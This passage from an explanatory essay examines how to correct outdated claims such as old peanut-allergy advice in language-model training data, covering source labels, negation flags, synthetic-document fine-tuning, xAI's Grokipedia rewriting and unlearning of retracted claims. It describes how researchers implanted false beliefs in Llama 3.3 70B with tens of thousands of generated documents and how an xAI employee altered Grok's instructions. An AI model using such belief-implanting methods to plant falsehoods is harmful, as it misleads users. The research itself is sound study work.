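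They also tested imperfect tags. When each tag was correct for only 95% of its definitions, the model absorbed the false definitions tagged "reliable" more than the true ones tagged "unreliable", even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted them. A respected medical journal with one superseded recommendation is much like that "reliable" tag. Labelling sources could therefore strengthen the old peanut advice, so a curator would need to label individual claims or documents.

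The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activations which tag an alias had carried. It could when the tag came between the alias and the person's name, but not when the tag came first in the definition. So a label at the top of a document may change how strongly the model learns a claim without enabling it to recall that the claim was labelled. A curator who wants the model to explain that the peanut advice is outdated might do better to put the correction in the same sentence as the advice.

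The result seems to conflict with a finding in *Believe It or Not*, the study that trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on artificial documents. The model learned the claims equally well whether the people and institutions in those documents were credible or fictional. But nothing in that training data rewarded the model for distinguishing between the sources.

### Documents that flag a claim as false

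The most worrying evidence about labels comes from *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026), which fine-tuned a model on documents that flag a claim as false. The model's rate of belief in the claim rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on the same documents without the flags raised it to 92.4%. The flags therefore reduced the increase by only about 4 percentage points, from 90 to 86.

The training objective may be one reason. A model lowers its loss on a flagged document by predicting the words of the false claim, just as it does on an unflagged one. It could do this by learning that the claim follows a flag, or by learning the claim itself. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents does little to teach it the difference, because the set contains no unflagged text about the subject.

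Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. In a side experiment, they replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", so that some statements linked an alias to a person and others denied the link. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model was more likely to name the person in the statement after "is" than after "is not". On questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, "is" had no advantage. False definitions also slightly reduced the model's accuracy in the main experiment. The team attributes this to the alias and the name appearing close together.

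These results don't contradict the success of Gracia's labels, which the models read in the prompt at the moment they had to answer.

The cost of a leaky label is easy to estimate with the invented peanut corpus. Suppose all 900 old pages carry a label, and let λ be the strength with which a labelled page still teaches the old advice for unlabelled questions, compared with an ordinary page. A model that matches frequencies would then give the new advice a probability of

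100 / (100 + 900λ).

If λ is 0, labelling works as well as deleting every old page and keeps the history in the corpus. The new advice gets 53% if λ is 0.1 and 18% if λ is 0.5. Reaching 90% would require a λ of about 0.012. The figures from *Negation Neglect* suggest that λ can be far from zero, but they can't be converted into a value of λ because belief was near its ceiling with and without the flags.

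Adding the labels during pretraining might work better. A pretraining corpus contains huge numbers of corrections, retractions and debunked rumours, along with other text that shows which version people accept. Learning what the labels mean helps the model predict that other text. Fine-tuning on a few subjects provides nothing comparable. But a pretraining corpus also contains many unlabelled copies of the old claim, including any that a classifier misses. Only an experiment that adds the labels during pretraining can show which effect is stronger.

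It is also unclear whether "outdated" would work better than "false" as a label. Labelling a claim "false" contradicts the text that asserts it, whereas "outdated" can be consistent with the old advice, because paediatricians did recommend waiting until age three. The model could therefore learn both the label and the advice, and connect the advice with the past. But "outdated" is a weaker warning, and plenty of text with old dates is still correct. An experiment could compare the two labels on the same documents by asking the model what doctors advise now and what they advised in 2000.

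Developers could reduce the risk by changing which words count towards the training loss. MeCo computes the loss on the document but not on its label. For superseded text, it makes more sense to do the reverse, masking the loss on the old sentence but not on the note that corrects it. The locally corrected passage is a simpler remedy, because every word in it is true and the current advice comes straight after the old.

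### Adding documents that state the current view

A developer can also leave the old text unchanged and have a language model write new documents that give the current advice. *Believe It or Not* is the most thorough study of how deeply a model absorbs claims taught this way, although the 24 claims it used were false ones, not corrections. For each claim, the team generated about 40,000 documents of around 500 tokens each, in forms such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

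The trained model repeated the claims when asked, and it also used all but the most absurd of them in practical tasks. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where a belief about oven temperature matters only indirectly. The model also mostly kept to the claims when the team told it that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against it. Models given the claims only in the prompt often abandoned them under the same pressure.

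Varied documents worked no better than paraphrases of a single description when the team asked about a claim directly, but much better when the claim mattered only indirectly. For the peanut advice, a developer would therefore want recipes, clinic leaflets and answers to worried parents as well as restatements of the guideline. The test should also be varied, and could include a request for a weekly menu for a six-month-old with severe eczema. Consistency between documents and clear statements of the claim also helped a lot, while realistic presentation hardly mattered.

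Generating the full set of 40,000 documents for one claim cost about $80, and the model usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Full sets for 1,000 superseded claims would cost about $80,000 and add 20 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 32-trillion-token corpus. Nobody knows whether the same number of documents would be enough in pretraining, where the corpus would also contain all the old copies of the superseded claims.

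The more probable a model found a false claim before training, the more thoroughly it adopted the claim afterwards. It adopted claims about recent events thoroughly even when they contradicted the training data. A claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was much more fragile. The model used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Current medical advice should be among the easier claims to teach, since it fits the trials and guidelines that a model has already read. Where the advice contradicts a theory repeated in thousands of older documents, the model might learn to give the new advice but still explain it with the old theory.

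The study also tested whether a pattern in the internal activations of a smaller Llama model could separate implanted false claims from true statements. It found such a pattern for most of the claims, but not for the most plausible ones. The pattern may reflect quirks of the artificial documents more than disbelief, but it shows that a model that gives the right answer may still store that answer differently from what it learned in pretraining.

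### Elon Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, proposed rewriting on a far larger scale. Grok had answered that more political violence since 2016 had come from the right than from the left. Musk called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", although Grok had cited government data (Gold, *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*). Within three days he announced that the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" (Business Today, 2025), and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. His reason, according to The Decoder, was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

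Developers who worry about superseded claims can agree with Musk that training text contains many errors. The criticism was mostly about who would decide what counts as an error. Gold describes experts' concern that Musk was trying to make the next Grok in his own image. The Decoder points out that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions so that it ignored sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said nobody had authorised it.

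Musk also asked users of the social network X to send in statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" for use in training. PolitiFact found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. An open call like this has no step for checking the evidence behind a statement, and the people who reply are probably not representative of qualified specialists.

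The clearest product of the idea so far is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Musk had said in September that Grok examines a source such as a Wikipedia page, decides "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrites the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). It isn't clear whether xAI has pretrained a model on text rewritten in this way, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown outside the company.

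Grokipedia shows how hard such a collection is to maintain. A writer for Prospect found that Grok had invented the subtitle of their first book. Readers can suggest a correction with a source, but Grok has to check it and make the change. At first, a decision typically took about three minutes. Around 24 April 2026 the decisions almost stopped, according to Lawfare, which later counted 13,002 suggestions still waiting. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reported the stoppage in August. Updates have since resumed, according to Монахова's Russian news article *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*.

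During those months, any claim that specialists overturned would have stayed on the site as current. Ordinary web pages also go out of date, but their many owners update them at different times. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Adair also credits Grok with being good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. That skill could help curators find small correction notices among billions of pages.

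### Problems with a rewritten corpus

A rewriting model may have learned the same outdated claim it is supposed to correct. Suppose 900 pages in a dataset say that babies should avoid peanuts until age three, and 100 pages give the newer advice. A model that learned the old advice could rewrite those 100 pages to match it, leaving the developer with 1,000 outdated pages. A newer model is less likely to make this mistake with well-known reversals, but its knowledge is least reliable for recent ones, where correction matters most.

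An outdated page can mislead the model rewriting it. When Ahmed and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 an outdated document, it abandoned most of the medical answers it had previously got right, and a rewriter always works from an outdated document. In the same study, other models reliably switched to the current answer once the researchers stated in the prompt when the old advice had stopped applying. The developer should therefore give the rewriter the current guideline and state explicitly what it replaced, which still requires a list of superseded claims.

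Even with that information, some rewrites will be incomplete. Zeng and colleagues tested models on a task close to this one, and the strongest model left out something clinically important in about 22% of cases. A rewriter updating peanut advice could easily drop the allergy test, or the rule that a child who reacts to a supervised feeding should strictly avoid peanut.

Mistakes by a single rewriter also tend to be uniform. Suppose a model rewrites text about 1,000 superseded claims and has the wrong answer for 20 of them. For each of those 20, every page that discusses the claim could end up with the same error. Human authors who get something wrong usually disagree with other authors, and often with each other. Truth discovery depends on that disagreement, and so would a model that learns from context which version to prefer. In Krestnikov's arithmetic experiments, consistent errors competed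 with correct answers better than random ones did, which suggests why uniform mistakes matter.

Models can retain errors of this kind long after learning them. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted false paragraphs into the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Google model. After training on 200 differently worded versions of one paragraph, the model still recalled its key words 10,000 training steps later. Paragraphs that contradicted common knowledge lasted longer than ordinary ones or the same words in random order. They also affected unrelated answers. For example, a model trained on the claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago went on to use 79 for their running speed. Most of these experiments used only two examples per training step, so one paragraph had far more influence than it would have in pretraining.

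Finally, rewriting falsifies the historical record. A version of the academy's 2000 statement rewritten to recommend early peanuts would give good advice but misreport what the academy said. A model trained on it couldn't explain why an old medical file contains advice to wait, or why the LEAP trial surprised anyone. In 1985, the same treatment would have changed Marshall and Warren's early papers on ulcers to match the mistaken consensus of the time. A developer can avoid this by keeping the original and adding the rewritten text as a separate document. Because the old claim then remains in the corpus, the original needs a label, a lower weight or masking.

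### Removing a claim from a trained model

When a claim is overturned after training, a developer could try to remove it from the model, a process called unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* tests several unlearning methods on claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. The retracted set has 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024 and that appear in Dolma, an open training corpus.

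The researchers wrote several questions about each claim and split them into two sets. They trained the model to forget the answers to one set, then tested it on the other. If training had removed the claim itself, the scores on both sets should fall. They also tested the model on facts it should keep, taken from the same papers and from papers they cite.

One of their methods, gradient difference, makes the old answers less probable while continuing to train on facts worth keeping. Each step changes the parameters θ to

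θ − η*w*_r∇L_retain + η*w*_f∇L_forget,

where L_retain and L_forget are the losses on the two kinds of question, η is the size of the step, and the weights *w* set the balance between keeping and forgetting. A second method, negative preference optimisation, penalises the old answers by comparison with the original model, and the team combined it with the same kind of training on retained facts. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on the retracted claims before and after unlearning, along with scores on MMLU, the general test of academic knowledge.

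| Model, method and question set used for unlearning | Questions used | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, gradient difference, first set | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, gradient difference, second set | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference, first set | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
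| Llama 3 8B, negative preference, first set | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

In the first and third rows, accuracy fell mainly on the questions used for unlearning, by 43 and 17 percentage points, compared with 6 points and 1 point on the other questions. The paper concludes from its results as a whole that these methods suppress answers to particular questions more than the claims behind them. The second row fits this less well, since accuracy on the other questions fell by 33 points, although a looser measure based on shared words fell by only 12. In the last row, forgetting spread to both sets of questions, but the model's general knowledge score also fell by almost 14 points. Its 12.8% accuracy on the other questions is probably worse than guessing, as many of them offer only two to four options. The training may therefore have taught the model to avoid the right option without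 removing the claim.

The models and the set of retracted claims are small, so larger models may behave differently. The researchers suspect that claims more firmly established in the pretraining text are harder to remove. If so, famous superseded claims with thousands of copies, such as the old peanut advice, would be the hardest to correct afterwards.

Unlearning also doesn't teach the model the current advice. A model that has forgotten the advice to wait until age three still doesn't know that some babies should start at four to six months, and it may no longer be able to explain what doctors used to recommend. In the experiments with false statements about capital cities, training on the true statements suppressed the false answers. For a model already in use, training it on varied documents that state the current advice and mention what it replaced therefore looks like a better first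 repair than unlearning.
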